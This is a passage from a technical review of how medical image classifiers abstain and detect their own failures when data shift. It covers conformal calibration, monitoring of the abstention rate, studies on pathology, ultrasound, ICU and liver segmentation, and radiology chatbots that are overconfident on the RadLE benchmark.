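The framework of Klivans and colleagues has the same limit. They define $\lambda$ as the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any single function in the class can reach, and prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate better than a constant multiple of $\lambda$. When two agencies disagree about many images, no function fits both sets of labels, so $\lambda$ is large. Their test must also accept unchanged inputs with high probability, so it usually misses this change.

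Detecting the disagreement requires information from outside the image. Labels from the new clinic would reveal it, and a written record of the clinic's grading scale might too. The argument assumes unchanged inputs, so it does not apply to a system that also receives the grading scale as input.

### Repairing the guarantee

Weighted conformal methods reuse the old calibration labels but count each scan according to how common scans like it are at the new site:

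$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Suppose 1,000 accepted calibration scans include 100 from patients over 70, with 8 errors, and 900 from younger patients, with 12 errors. The selective risk is 2.0%. If half the accepted scans at the new clinic come from patients over 70, each older patient's scan gets a weight of 5 and each younger patient's a weight of 0.56. The weighted risk is 4.7%. This estimate is less precise because 100 scans carry half the weight, so the 1,000 scans provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

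Weighting the calibration scans requires unlabelled scans from the new site to estimate the weights. It also assumes strict covariate shift, meaning that the relation between input and label is the same at both sites. Every kind of scan at the new site must also have occurred in the old data. Weighting can therefore correct for an older patient population if the calibration set contains some older patients, but not for a new scanner whose images look unlike all the old ones, because there are no suitable old scans to weight.

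Conformal methods usually output a set of labels that contains the true one with a stated probability, say 95%. A system can abstain unless the set contains exactly one label. The 95% applies to all scans together, so the error rate among accepted scans can be above 5%.

Recalibration on local labels makes fewer assumptions. Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem holds for any distribution, so the hospital can run the same procedure on labelled scans from the new machine, whether the images or the labels have changed. The hospital must wait for confirmed diagnoses and label a random sample of the new scans, including those the rule accepts. Radiologists already review scans, but only the rejected ones, so those reviews can't be used to count silent failures.

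In the running example, the new machine has 30 errors among 110 accepted scans, and the 95% bound is about 35%. Moving the threshold would probably not bring the risk under 5%, since that takes at least 59 accepted scans without an error and the score hardly separates right from wrong readings on this machine. The procedure would then certify no threshold, and the hospital would have to send all the new scans to radiologists until it had a better score or classifier. Repeated recalibration also uses up confidence. Twelve independent monthly certificates at 95% each have up to a 46% chance that at least one is wrong, so a hospital that wants 95% for the whole year should use about $\delta=0.05/12$ each month. (A model update also calls for a new threshold.)

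Monitoring the abstention rate needs no labels. On the familiar machine, the rule rejects 7.5% of scans, or 75 in 1,000. With the new machine in use, it rejects 150 in 1,000, about nine standard deviations more than expected. If the new machine supplies only 5% of scans, the expected number is 94 in 1,000. That is only 2.3 standard deviations above 75, and confirming the increase may take several thousand scans.

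A result by Goldwasser and colleagues makes the meaning of a rise precise. For any fixed rejection rule,

$$P_Q(\text{rejected}) \le P_P(\text{rejected}) + \lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV}.$$

The rule rejects 45% of scans from the new machine and 7.5% from the old one, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of scans is at least 0.375, apart from sampling error. A large rise in rejections is therefore evidence that the inputs have changed and that the old certificate no longer applies. It does not show that the classifier is making more errors, because the new scans may be unfamiliar but easy to classify.

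A steady abstention rate is much weaker evidence, because the rate also stays steady when only the labels change or when a network misreads new images with its usual confidence. Monitoring can show when a hospital urgently needs new labels, but a hospital that labels scans only after an alarm will miss these two cases. It should also check a small random sample of accepted scans at regular intervals.

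## Tests on medical image classifiers

A hospital considering a rejection rule needs to know whether the rule removes errors on its own images, which will differ from the training data. Published tests often don't measure this directly. Some use images from new hospitals but measure only whether a score flags them as unfamiliar, while others measure how abstention changes the results, but on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data.

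### Tissue slides from new hospitals and scanners

Camelyon17 is a collection of digitised slides of lymph-node tissue from five medical centres in the Netherlands. A classifier predicts whether small tiles cut from each slide contain breast cancer that has spread. The centres used three kinds of scanner, so researchers can test a classifier on a real shift in the images by training it on some centres and testing it on others.

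Rabanser and Papernot studied how far selective classifiers fall short of a perfect ranking, and used Camelyon17 to test a shift between hospitals. They also tested artificial shifts, using corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and points in two interlocking crescents that they sheared, rotated or moved after training. The gap to a perfect ranking grew with the shift, so they conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs and that classifiers become confidently wrong.

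The first half of that conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because the distance to the ideal curve also grows when a classifier makes more errors. At 50% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% for any classifier that is right at least half the time. If a score ranks predictions at random, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls 5 percentage points short of this ideal and one with 70% accuracy falls 30 points short, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases. The measurements show that a hospital would accept more errors after the shift, but not how much of the increase comes from worse ranking.

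Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result on Camelyon17 in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They trained on three centres that use 3DHistech scanners and tested on 255,968 tiles from the other two, which use Philips and Hamamatsu scanners. Their method, CreDRO, is an ensemble of five networks trained with different degrees of emphasis on difficult images. In each training step, the first network learns only from the half of the images on which it currently does worst. The next three use their worst 62.5%, 75% and 87.5%, and the last uses all the images. Difficult images may resemble groups that are rare in the training data but more common elsewhere, so varying the emphasis on them is meant to prepare the five networks for different amounts of shift.

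The score is the width of the range of the five networks' tumour probabilities. An ensemble that outputs such a range is called credal. If the networks give a tile probabilities of 0.62, 0.70, 0.75, 0.81 and 0.90, the width is 0.28, and the rule rejects the tiles with the widest ranges first. CreDRO had the best accuracy on accepted tiles, averaged over all rejection rates. It also did best when Wang and colleagues measured the improvement as a share of the errors that each ensemble made without abstaining, so its advantage did not come only from a more accurate classifier.

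CreDE, an older credal ensemble, did badly in the same test, and its accuracy fell as it rejected more tiles. Each of its networks outputs a lower and an upper probability directly. The ensemble's ranges were narrower overall and hardly differed between right and wrong predictions.

The test compared only three ensembles, CreDRO, CreDE and an ordinary one, and ranked the predictions of all three by how far their networks' probabilities diverged. This score has the same weakness as mutual information, since a blurred tile is accepted first if all five networks give it the same uncertain probabilities. Wang and colleagues did not include the plain MSP of the averaged prediction, which would avoid this mistake and is the obvious alternative for a hospital that already has an ensemble. The evidence is also weaker than the number of tiles suggests, because they all come from fewer than 50 slides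 at two centres, and tiles from one slide share the same staining and patient.

### Recognising a new machine or recognising a mistake

Fetal ultrasound gives the most direct test of whether a better OOD detector makes a better rejection rule. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to sort images into four standard views: abdomen, brain, femur and thorax. They tested them on images from a second site with similarly advanced scanners, and on images from African clinics with simpler machines and lower image quality. With all eight uncertainty methods they used, accuracy was lower at the second site than at the home site, and lower still on the African images.

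The uncertainty score normally comes from the network that makes the diagnosis, but Wong and colleagues also tried scores from networks trained for other tasks. Some networks were trained to recognise which of three scanner models took an image, some to recognise the type of image, and some to estimate the mother's weight group. With four tasks, eight uncertainty methods and five training runs of each combination, they had 160 networks.

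The networks trained to recognise scanners were clearly the best at telling images from the two new sites apart from familiar ones, with almost every uncertainty method. But when Wong and colleagues used the same scores to decide which images the view classifier should refuse, the view classifier's own uncertainty generally gave higher accuracy among accepted images than the scanner networks' did.

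The reversal makes sense given what each network has learned. The scanner network depends on texture and noise, so it has low confidence on a grainy image from an unfamiliar machine, even if the outline of the skull is clear and the view classifier labels the view correctly. It has high confidence on an image taken at an awkward angle by a familiar machine, because it recognizes the machine, but that confidence doesn't indicate whether the image shows a femur or something else.

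The result was different for images of other parts of the fetus, which belong to none of the four views. For images from the home site, the view classifier's uncertainty was by far the best OOD score. For images from the second site, the scanner networks did slightly better, perhaps because some of these images came from different probes or settings. As with any semantic shift, every label the classifier gives these images is wrong, so detecting OOD images also detects errors.

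CreDE is a second example of the mismatch. With five networks, it recognised OOD photographs slightly better than an ordinary ensemble did on all five of Wang and colleagues' test sets, which included house numbers and pictures of clothing. But on the tissue slides, its accuracy fell as it rejected more. The two tests used different data, so this is only suggestive, but CreDE would have been a poor choice for a hospital that picked it because of its OOD results.

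Wong and colleagues conclude from their results that a system that monitors whether incoming data have changed, for instance to decide when to retrain, should use the best OOD detector, while a system that refers doubtful cases to clinicians should use the score that works best for abstention. Their comparison shows which scores are better for each purpose, but not whether they are good enough for a clinic to rely on.

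### Detecting unfamiliar medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent test of OOD scores on medical images. It applies 24 scores to three classifiers and 14 datasets. The first classifier sorts crops of tumour tissue into dividing cells, cells that only look like they are dividing, and everything else. The second identifies the instrument, if any, visible in video of gallbladder operations. The third distinguishes brain MRI scans of healthy people from those of Alzheimer's patients. Almost all the shifts are real: other scanners, other tumours, smoke from burning tissue, and unfamiliar instruments.

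The table gives the OOD AUROC for four of the scores. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far an image's features extend in directions where the training features hardly vary. The multi-layer Mahalanobis score uses features from several stages of the network instead of only the last.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis | ViM | Multi-layer Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue: other scanners | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
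| Tissue: other tumour types, often also other scanners | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Surgery: smoke | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Surgery: other instruments | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Surgery: bowel polyps and eye operations | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Brain: another scanner or type of MRI image | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Brain: strokes, tumours, CT scans | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

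MSP did no better than chance on average and sometimes much worse. Its AUROC for smoke was 0.32, so the classifier was usually more confident on a smoky frame than on a clear one. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, MSP accepted an average of 92% of the images with other tumours, instruments or brain conditions, compared with 49% for ViM.

The instrument classifier's average confidence was 79% when it labelled a familiar frame "grasper" and 94% when it gave the same label to robotic instruments from operations on pigs. The features of the robotic instruments lay mostly near those of the graspers, and the classifier tended to choose this label for any instrument that did not clearly belong to another class. A confidence threshold that rejected these mistakes would also have rejected most of the real graspers.

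Some of the low figures are harmless, however. The bowel images come from a collection of 1,000 pictures of polyps. According to the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, only ten contain a surgical instrument, so "no instrument" is the correct answer for 99% of them. The classifier often gave this answer with more confidence than on familiar frames, which lowers MSP's score in an OOD test but would raise it in a test of failure detection. Moderate smoke may not affect the answer either, since it often drifts through parts of the picture away from the instrument.

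Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the near-perfect results in the right-hand column may be misleading, because the early stages of a network respond to edges and colours, which change with the scanner. The score separated one set of tumour cells almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory all differed from the training data. It did much worse on another set that differed only in the type of tumour. The score therefore mainly detects new equipment, and the ultrasound results suggest that this may be a poor guide to errors.

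The method also relied on OOD images that a hospital would not have. It learns how to weight the stages of the network from a sample of familiar and OOD images, and Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the settings of all 24 methods on images from the same OOD datasets they used for the test. The comparison included only 251 tissue crops, 427 surgical frames from a single operation, and 181 brain scans as familiar images.

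Scores based on features did better than scores based on class probabilities in all three settings, whereas the reverse was true on ordinary photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may keep the training features closer together and make outliers easier to detect. Their result is compatible with the finding by Jaeger and colleagues that MSP does well on mild shifts, because Jaeger and colleagues tested how well scores detect errors, while Gutbrod and colleagues tested how well they detect unfamiliar images.

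### Intensive care patients, without any shift

Abstention can give disappointing results even without a deliberate shift between training and test data. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) studied models that predict which of 25 medical conditions an intensive care patient has. One model used only measurements from the patient's electronic record, another used only the chest X-ray, and a third, MedFuse, combined the two. The training and test patients were different people from the same data source.

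The tests measured how well the models separated patients with a condition from patients without it. The AUROC here is the probability that a patient with the condition gets a higher predicted probability than one without it, which differs from the error AUROC in earlier sections. The patients with the highest entropy were then rejected, the AUROC was recalculated for the rest, and the results were averaged over many thresholds. The same was done with AUPRC, which summarises what fraction of the flagged patients have the condition as the model flags more patients.

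| Model | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, with abstention | AUPRC, all patients | AUPRC, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.371 | 0.292 |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 0.350 | 0.342 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.396 |
| MedFuse, temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.398 |
| MedFuse, rare conditions weighted more | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.447 | 0.532 |

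Abstention lowered both measures for all three basic models, though only slightly for the X-ray model. It also lowered both for two other designs that combine records and X-rays. Temperature scaling made almost no difference, as one would expect for a yes-or-no prediction.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the drop to poor calibration for patients who have the condition. MedFuse's average calibration error was 2.1% over all patients, but 49.2% over those with the condition and 8.9% over those without it. The conditions with the largest calibration errors among patients who had them also tended to have the worst results with abstention.

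This explanation is uncertain, because a perfectly calibrated model can produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a predicted probability of 0.5, and 50 of them have the condition. The other 900 have a predicted probability of 0.05, and 45 of them have it. Both probabilities match the observed rates exactly. Yet among the 95 patients with the condition, the predicted probabilities are on average 71 percentage points too low, while among the other 905 they are only 7 points too high. The 71-point gap is large because the condition is rare and the model has limited information.

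Abstention also lowers the AUROC in this example from 0.74 to 0.5, because rejecting the 100 uncertain patients out of 1,000 leaves 900 with identical predictions. Yet the error rate falls from 9.5% over all patients to 5% among those accepted. A lower AUROC after abstention therefore does not necessarily mean a higher error rate among accepted patients.

The clinical problem is that all 45 remaining patients with the condition get a confident "no", and no clinician reviews them. For a rare disease, an entropy threshold tends to send borderline cases to review while accepting the predictions for patients whose illness the model has missed altogether.

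The last row of the table shows the results of an attempted fix, in which Lechuga López and colleagues gave more weight during training to patients with rare conditions. This led the model to assign higher probabilities to those conditions. Abstention then improved the results on average, although the overall calibration error rose from 2.1% to 4.9%. The paper describes the gains as small, dependent on the condition and rarely significant, so a few conditions may account for much of the average improvement.

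### Why referring more cases can raise the error rate

Two studies from 2023 help explain how abstention can increase the share of wrong predictions among those accepted. One, by Bungert and colleagues, examined silent failures in medical images. The plain softmax score had an AURC of 0.544% on skin lesions without a shift and 49.3% on lesion types withheld from training. None of the other scores was reliable on the withheld types either.

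Random ranking gives an AURC about equal to the classifier's overall error rate. An AURC of 49.3% therefore means either that the classifier was wrong on about half or more of the test images, or that its confidence ranked them worse than chance. In both cases a clinic would have accepted many wrong answers at most thresholds. Bungert and colleagues created the shift by choosing which lesions to withhold, but the images were real, and a clinic can easily encounter a form of a disease that the training set lacked.

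DEGRE, a method for selective classification, reportedly reduces AURC by an average of 68.2% across twelve datasets. The same reduction on the unseen lesions would still leave an AURC of 15.7%, about 29 times the AURC without a shift. An average over datasets can also hide a failure on one of them, and part of a reduction in AURC may come from a more accurate classifier.

The other study, by Srivastava and colleagues (2023), concerns diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that doctors look for in photographs of the eye. The researchers trained a model on images from the United States and tested it on images from India, a real distribution shift. As the model referred more cases to a doctor, it did worse on those it kept. This happened because it confidently labelled many healthy eyes as diseased, so the less confident predictions it referred were more often right.

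The condition for this reversal is simple. Let $R(c)$ be the selective risk at coverage $c$, and let $m(c)$ be the error rate among the predictions closest to the threshold, which are the next ones the rule would reject. Then

$$\frac{dR}{dc} = \frac{m(c)-R(c)}{c}.$$

Rejecting the predictions at the threshold lowers the risk if they are wrong more often than the accepted ones on average, and raises it if they are wrong less often. The same condition explains CreDE's results on tissue slides.

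A made-up example with 1,000 eye photographs shows the effect. The model labels every eye in the group it is most confident about as diseased and every other eye as healthy.

| Confidence | Photographs | Model's answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | Diseased | 160 |
| Medium | 400 | Healthy | 20 |
| Low | 200 | Healthy | 30 |

Without abstention, the error rate is 21%. Referring the 200 least confident cases to a doctor removes a group with an error rate of only 15%, so the selective risk rises to 22.5% (180 of 800). Referring the medium-confidence group as well raises it to 40% (160 of 400), because the doctor then reads 600 photographs and the model classifies only the group on which it does worst.

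A single confidence threshold cannot fix this, because the worst predictions are among the most confident, but a rule that takes the predicted label into account can. If the clinic refers every eye that the model labels diseased and accepts the other 600 answers, the selective risk is 8.3%. In a screening programme this may add little work, since a patient with a positive result would see an eye doctor anyway. But the clinic has to know which label is unreliable, and it can only learn this by checking a sample of its own photographs, including some that the model labelled with high confidence. In another country or with another camera, the model might instead label diseased eyes healthy with high confidence, and the same rule would accept those errors.

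Selective risk also gives equal weight to false alarms and missed disease. The 160 false alarms in the example lead to unnecessary appointments, while the 50 diseased eyes that the model classifies as healthy may go untreated. Referring the 200 least confident cases catches 30 of those 50, so a programme mainly concerned with missed disease could reasonably prefer that rule even though it raises selective risk.

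### Kinds of shift that abstention has handled

The best evidence for abstention under a real shift comes from tests on new clinics and scanners that image the same kind of tissue or anatomy. On fetal ultrasound, the diagnostic network's uncertainty was a better guide to when to abstain than a detector of images from new machines. On slides from two new centres, CreDRO's accuracy rose as it rejected more cases, but CreDE failed on the same slides. Success at a new site therefore depends on the choice of score, and results from the training hospital may not reveal which score will work.

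Abstention has performed much worse on unseen forms of a known disease and on objects from outside the training classes. In the skin and surgical examples, the new images had features, such as a rough surface like that of a malignant lesion, that the classifier had learned to associate with a particular wrong answer. An unfamiliar lesion that looks like a familiar one can strengthen the evidence for the wrong class, in which case rejecting low-confidence predictions does not remove the error. Blur or noise, by contrast, may weaken the evidence for every class and so lower the classifier's confidence.

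Scores based on features can detect some of these cases. They detected strokes and tumours in brain scans almost perfectly, but detected unfamiliar tumour cells only slightly better than chance unless the scanner had also changed. The retinopathy study shows that when the country and patient population change, errors can be concentrated among the most confident predictions.

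## Tests on segmentation, pathology slides and general-purpose models

Segmentation models draw outlines instead of choosing labels. A liver model, for example, marks every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) in a CT scan that it classifies as liver, and doctors use the result to measure the organ or plan an operation. A failure is an outline that someone would have to redraw substantially before using it. Rejection rules have caught these failures more reliably than they have caught wrong labels, although the most striking result is based on only 18 failures.

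### Liver scans from routine care

In the preprint *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested six scores on a model already deployed at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. They set the thresholds using routine scans from 400 patients and ran an internal test on routine scans from another 400, with one scan per patient. An external test used scans of 100 patients from 69 sites in seven countries. These scans came from 31 scanner models, compared with 10 in the internal test, and the patients were younger (median age 58, compared with 66).

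No correct outlines existed for these scans, so two radiologists and a postdoctoral researcher in interventional radiology judged the model's outlines by eye. They each scored every outline from 1 to 5, where 3 or lower meant it needed major editing, and a majority vote decided whether it was a failure. The model failed on 13 internal and 5 external scans, most often by missing part of an enlarged left lobe. It also failed on some livers with many cysts or metastases, and on some scans with a distended stomach.

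The best scores used the fact that the model consists of five networks, which developers trained on different parts of the data and whose predictions the model combines into one outline. The Dice score measures how far two outlines $A$ and $B$ overlap:

$$D(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

The Dice score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. Five outlines make ten pairs, and the confidence score, called pairwise Dice, is the average Dice score of those pairs.

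Suppose a liver has a volume of 1,500 ml, and three of the five networks miss the same 300 ml of the left lobe while the other two outline everything. Six of the ten pairs then contain one complete and one incomplete outline, giving a Dice score of 2 × 1,200/2,700, or 0.89. The other four pairs have a score of 1, so the average is 0.93. If only one network misses that region, the average is 0.96, but the combined outline is probably fine, so rejecting it would be a false alarm. If all five miss it, the average is 1 and the score doesn't detect the error.

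Bennett and colleagues also introduced a variant that compares surfaces instead of volumes, because an error at the edge of a large organ can matter to a surgeon but barely change the volume overlap. It measures the share of the two surfaces that agree to within 2 mm. They rejected a scan when this share averaged less than about 99.7%, so even small disagreements triggered a review.

The table converts the published rates into numbers of scans (the internal false alarms are approximate).

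| Score | Internal failures caught (of 13) | Internal false alarms (of 387) | External failures caught (of 5) | External false alarms (of 95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7 | 77 | 2 | 46 |
| Energy | 4 | 58 | 0 | 38 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 10 | 143 | 5 | 44 |
| Pairwise Dice | 11 | 89 | 5 | 23 |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 13 | 46 | 5 | 22 |

Pairwise surface Dice caught every failure in both tests, while MSP caught 54% of the internal failures and 40% of the external ones. MSP did no better than chance on the external scans. It rejected 48 of the 100 scans and caught 2 of the 5 failures, while rejecting 48 at random would catch 2.4 on average.

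The good scores also require little extra computation here, because the liver model already runs all five networks on every scan and only their outlines need to be compared.

### What 18 failures can establish

The preprint gives a 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for the sensitivity of pairwise surface Dice, meaning the share of failures it catches. That interval is misleading. It comes from bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws scans at random from the sample, and a sample without any missed failures can never produce one. An exact calculation finds the lowest true sensitivity $s$ that is still compatible with catching all $n$ failures:

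$$s^n = 0.025.$$

The score caught all 13 failures on internal scans and all 5 on scans from elsewhere, but with so few failures, the lower ends of the 95% intervals are about 75% and 48%. The score could therefore miss a quarter of failures on internal scans, or half of those on scans from elsewhere, and still have produced these results by chance. Its advantage over ordinary pairwise Dice is also uncertain. The surface version caught only two more failures, which is not a statistically significant difference, although it also raised about half as many false alarms on the internal scans.

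Most alarms were false even for the best score. It accepted 88% of the 387 good internal outlines, but there were only 13 failures, so only about 13 of its 59 alarms (22%) were real. On the external scans, 5 of 27 were real. The same threshold rejected 15% of internal scans and 27% of external ones, so a hospital that began receiving more scans from elsewhere would have more to review, even if the model outlined them equally well.

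Reviewing 59 outlines is still considerably less work than reviewing 400. The rule accepted about 341 internal scans, and none of their outlines failed. This gives 95% confidence that the failure rate among accepted outlines is below 0.9%, compared with an observed 3.3% before any rejection. For the 73 accepted external scans, the upper limit is 4.0%, only slightly below the 5% failure rate that the hospital would have had without the rule.

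Another problem is that the definition of failure changed between setting the threshold and testing it. For the first cohort, a single radiologist decided which outlines needed major edits and found 52 failures in 400 scans. In the tests, the same radiologist marked about 40 internal scans (10%) as failures, but only 13 were failures by majority vote. At least about 27 outlines that this radiologist considered failures therefore counted as successes.

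The majority vote may have left mainly the obvious failures, which are likely to be easier to detect. The results on the first cohort fit this explanation. For pairwise surface Dice, sensitivity and specificity (the share of good outlines accepted) added up to 1.64 in that cohort and 1.88 in the internal test, even though thresholds usually do better on the data used to choose them. If specificity was also 88% in the first cohort, the score detected only about 76% of the failures there. A stricter definition of failure could also turn some of the 46 false alarms into correct detections, so it would not make every figure worse.

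Bennett and colleagues point out that setting a threshold requires examples of failure from the site where the model will be used, and that a good model produces few of them. The hospital may have to find new examples after each model update.

### Other organs

In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues tested pairwise Dice more broadly, on brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and COVID-19 lung lesions. The heart test included scanners from three manufacturers absent from the training data, and the prostate and lung tests included new institutions. The brain test had a larger share of low-grade tumours, which are often harder to outline, while the kidney test had no deliberate shift.

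They set the risk of each segmentation to 1 minus its Dice score against an expert's outline, so that slightly wrong outlines counted as slightly bad in the AURC. Pairwise Dice with an ensemble of five networks was consistently the best method, and its AURC was always close to that of a perfect ranking. The same score with Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one trained network, was a close second.

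The usual baseline, a single network's output entropy averaged over all voxels, clearly beat random ranking only on hearts and prostates. For kidney tumours and COVID-19 lesions, its AURC was more than 0.1 higher than the best method's, which means that at a typical threshold the accepted outlines had an average Dice score about 0.1 lower.

Zenk and colleagues repeated the ranking with a risk based on the distance between surfaces instead of Dice scores, and it changed little. This suggests that pairwise Dice did not do well just because the original risk was also based on Dice scores. The liver study removes most of the doubt about this, because people judged the failures there.

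The Mahalanobis score was the best OOD detector on most datasets, but it was not among the best at finding bad outlines. The fetal ultrasound images showed the same mismatch.

Disagreement between the networks revealed failures even under some severe shifts. Some of the new prostate scans showed an endorectal coil (a receiver placed in the patient's rectum), which appeared in none of the training scans. The networks failed badly on these scans, but often in different ways, so pairwise Dice could still detect the failures. However, there was a silent failure on one kidney scan, from data without a deliberate shift, where all five networks outlined masses outside the kidneys and agreed on the wrong region.

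A single network can also do much better if the score ignores confident background. Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024), in *Selective Prediction for Semantic Segmentation Using Post-Hoc Confidence Estimation*, proposed a score for hospitals that can only use an existing model's output. If $\hat p_j$ is the predicted probability that pixel $j$ belongs to the lesion, and $\hat y_j$ is 1 if the model includes that pixel and 0 if not, the score is

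$$\frac{2\sum_j \hat p_j\,\hat y_j}{\sum_j(\hat p_j+\hat y_j)}.$$

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and the model labels 100 of them as lesion with a probability of 0.6 each and the rest as background with a probability of 1. The average MSP is 0.996 because almost all the pixels are background. In a second image of the same size, the model labels 1,000 pixels as lesion with a probability of 0.9 each and is again certain about the background, so the average MSP is 0.99. The average is therefore higher for the image with the less certain lesion. The new score is 0.75 for the first image and 0.95 for the second.

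On images of the optic nerve from new sources, the average MSP had an AURC of 0.270, worse than the 0.228 of random ranking, while the new score had 0.146. On images of multiple sclerosis brain lesions from a new source, the AURC was 0.600 for the average MSP, 0.497 for random ranking and 0.338 for the new score. All three figures in each comparison come from the same network's outlines, so only the ranking differs.

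### Lung cancer slides

Pathology slides are too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts them into tiles, classifies each one and averages the results. TRUECAM, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, is a rejection system for such classifiers. It passes uncertain cases to pathologists, according to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where the project is based (PolyU, 2026). *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, an earlier preprint (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes how it works on two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

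TRUECAM changes the network so that tissues that look very different get very different features. This is meant to prevent the collapse seen in Li and colleagues' test, where the classifier gave dogs features similar to those of cats. The final layer is a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The system uses this uncertainty to reject slides outside the task, such as bladder tissue, before the classifier labels them. It then discards tiles that could belong to either type of cancer, so that they don't dilute the average.

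Conformal prediction then turns the patient's averaged result into a set of possible diagnoses. The simplest version scores each patient in a calibration set as 1 minus the probability of the true diagnosis, and finds the value that 95% of the scores do not exceed. If that value is 0.7, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give one diagnosis, while 0.6 and 0.4 give both, which TRUECAM counts as an abstention.

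On slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection, a standard network misclassified about 14 patients in the test. With TRUECAM set to a 5% error limit, the system abstained on about 15 patients and misclassified fewer than 4. Part of this improvement came from changes to the network, which raised its accuracy before any abstention from 84.3% to 87.5%. That would account for about 3 of the 10 errors avoided. These figures imply roughly 90 patients per test, of whom about 75 received a single diagnosis. The error rate among those 75 was about 5%, slightly higher than the rate over all patients, which is the one the conformal limit controls.

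Zhang and colleagues also mixed lung slides with an equal number of slides from other cancers, including bladder, eye and adrenal tumours. The original networks often labelled the other cancers as lung cancer. TRUECAM detected them reliably, and its error rates were the same as without them. These slides also came from TCGA, so the system could not have separated them by recognising a new data source, as some scores in *OpenMIBOOD* probably did. But tissue from another organ is fairly easy to detect. A third type of lung cancer would be a harder test and is a more likely source of error in a lung clinic.

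They trained the standard network on TCGA slides and tested it on slides from CPTAC, a separate collection from many American institutions. With the tile filter and the conformal step off, the altered network was 7.2% more accurate than the original on the CPTAC slides. With the conformal step on, the sets contained the true diagnosis at least as often as guaranteed at all three error limits tested.

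The preprint refers to calibration and test data for both collections, which suggests the researchers set the CPTAC limits using CPTAC slides. If so, the result confirms that a hospital can restore the guarantee with its own labels, as the theory predicts, but it does not show that a limit set on one collection holds on another. The test of the large pretrained pathology models did not cover a change of source, because the researchers trained and tested those classifiers within each collection.

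PolyU adds that TRUECAM also works on breast, brain and kidney cancers and on a task with 46 types of cancer.

### General-purpose models that may say "I don't know"

Chatbots that accept images can express doubt in words, so a test can ask them directly whether to abstain. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced a set of radiology cases for comparing such models with human experts. A follow-up from the same laboratory at Ashoka University in India, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), reported an accuracy of 51% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. The cases are deliberately complex, so these figures do not represent accuracy on ordinary radiology cases.

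A second version, RadLE 2.0, also measures abstention. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that 16 models diagnosed 200 cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if correct and loses the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly matching the radiologists, but it did not score the most points, presumably because it was confident in too many wrong answers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate index of how well a model refers difficult cases to a specialist. Open-weight models and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were frequently wrong, often with medium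 or high confidence. The researchers say that several models would have scored much better by abstaining more often.

The scoring rule is too lenient for clinical use. A fully confident answer gains 10 points if right and loses 10 if wrong, so an answer that is right with probability $p$ earns $10p-10(1-p)$ points on average. This is positive whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5, so a model maximises its score by answering every case on which it is more likely right than wrong. In the earlier example of Chow's rule, where an error was weighted 20 times as heavily as a review, a model should answer only when $p$ is at least 0.95.

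The total is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model's answers are. A model could earn 760 points by getting 76 cases right at full confidence and abstaining on the other 124, which gives a selective risk of zero. It could also earn 760 points by answering all 200 cases at full confidence and getting 62 wrong, which gives a selective risk of 31%. A hospital would therefore need to see each model's coverage and selective risk separately.

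It is also hard to say which of the 200 cases are OOD for a chatbot, because people outside the company that built it usually don't know which medical images it was trained on. RadLE 2.0 tests failure detection on difficult cases, and its results cannot show how much of the overconfidence comes from unfamiliar images.

### Skin images at a new clinic

*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) tests a clearer shift with four vision-language models, which choose a diagnosis by comparing a skin image with descriptions of each disease. Researchers set the thresholds on one image collection and tested the models on two others with different equipment and patients. Like TRUECAM, the system can return several diagnoses or reject an image.

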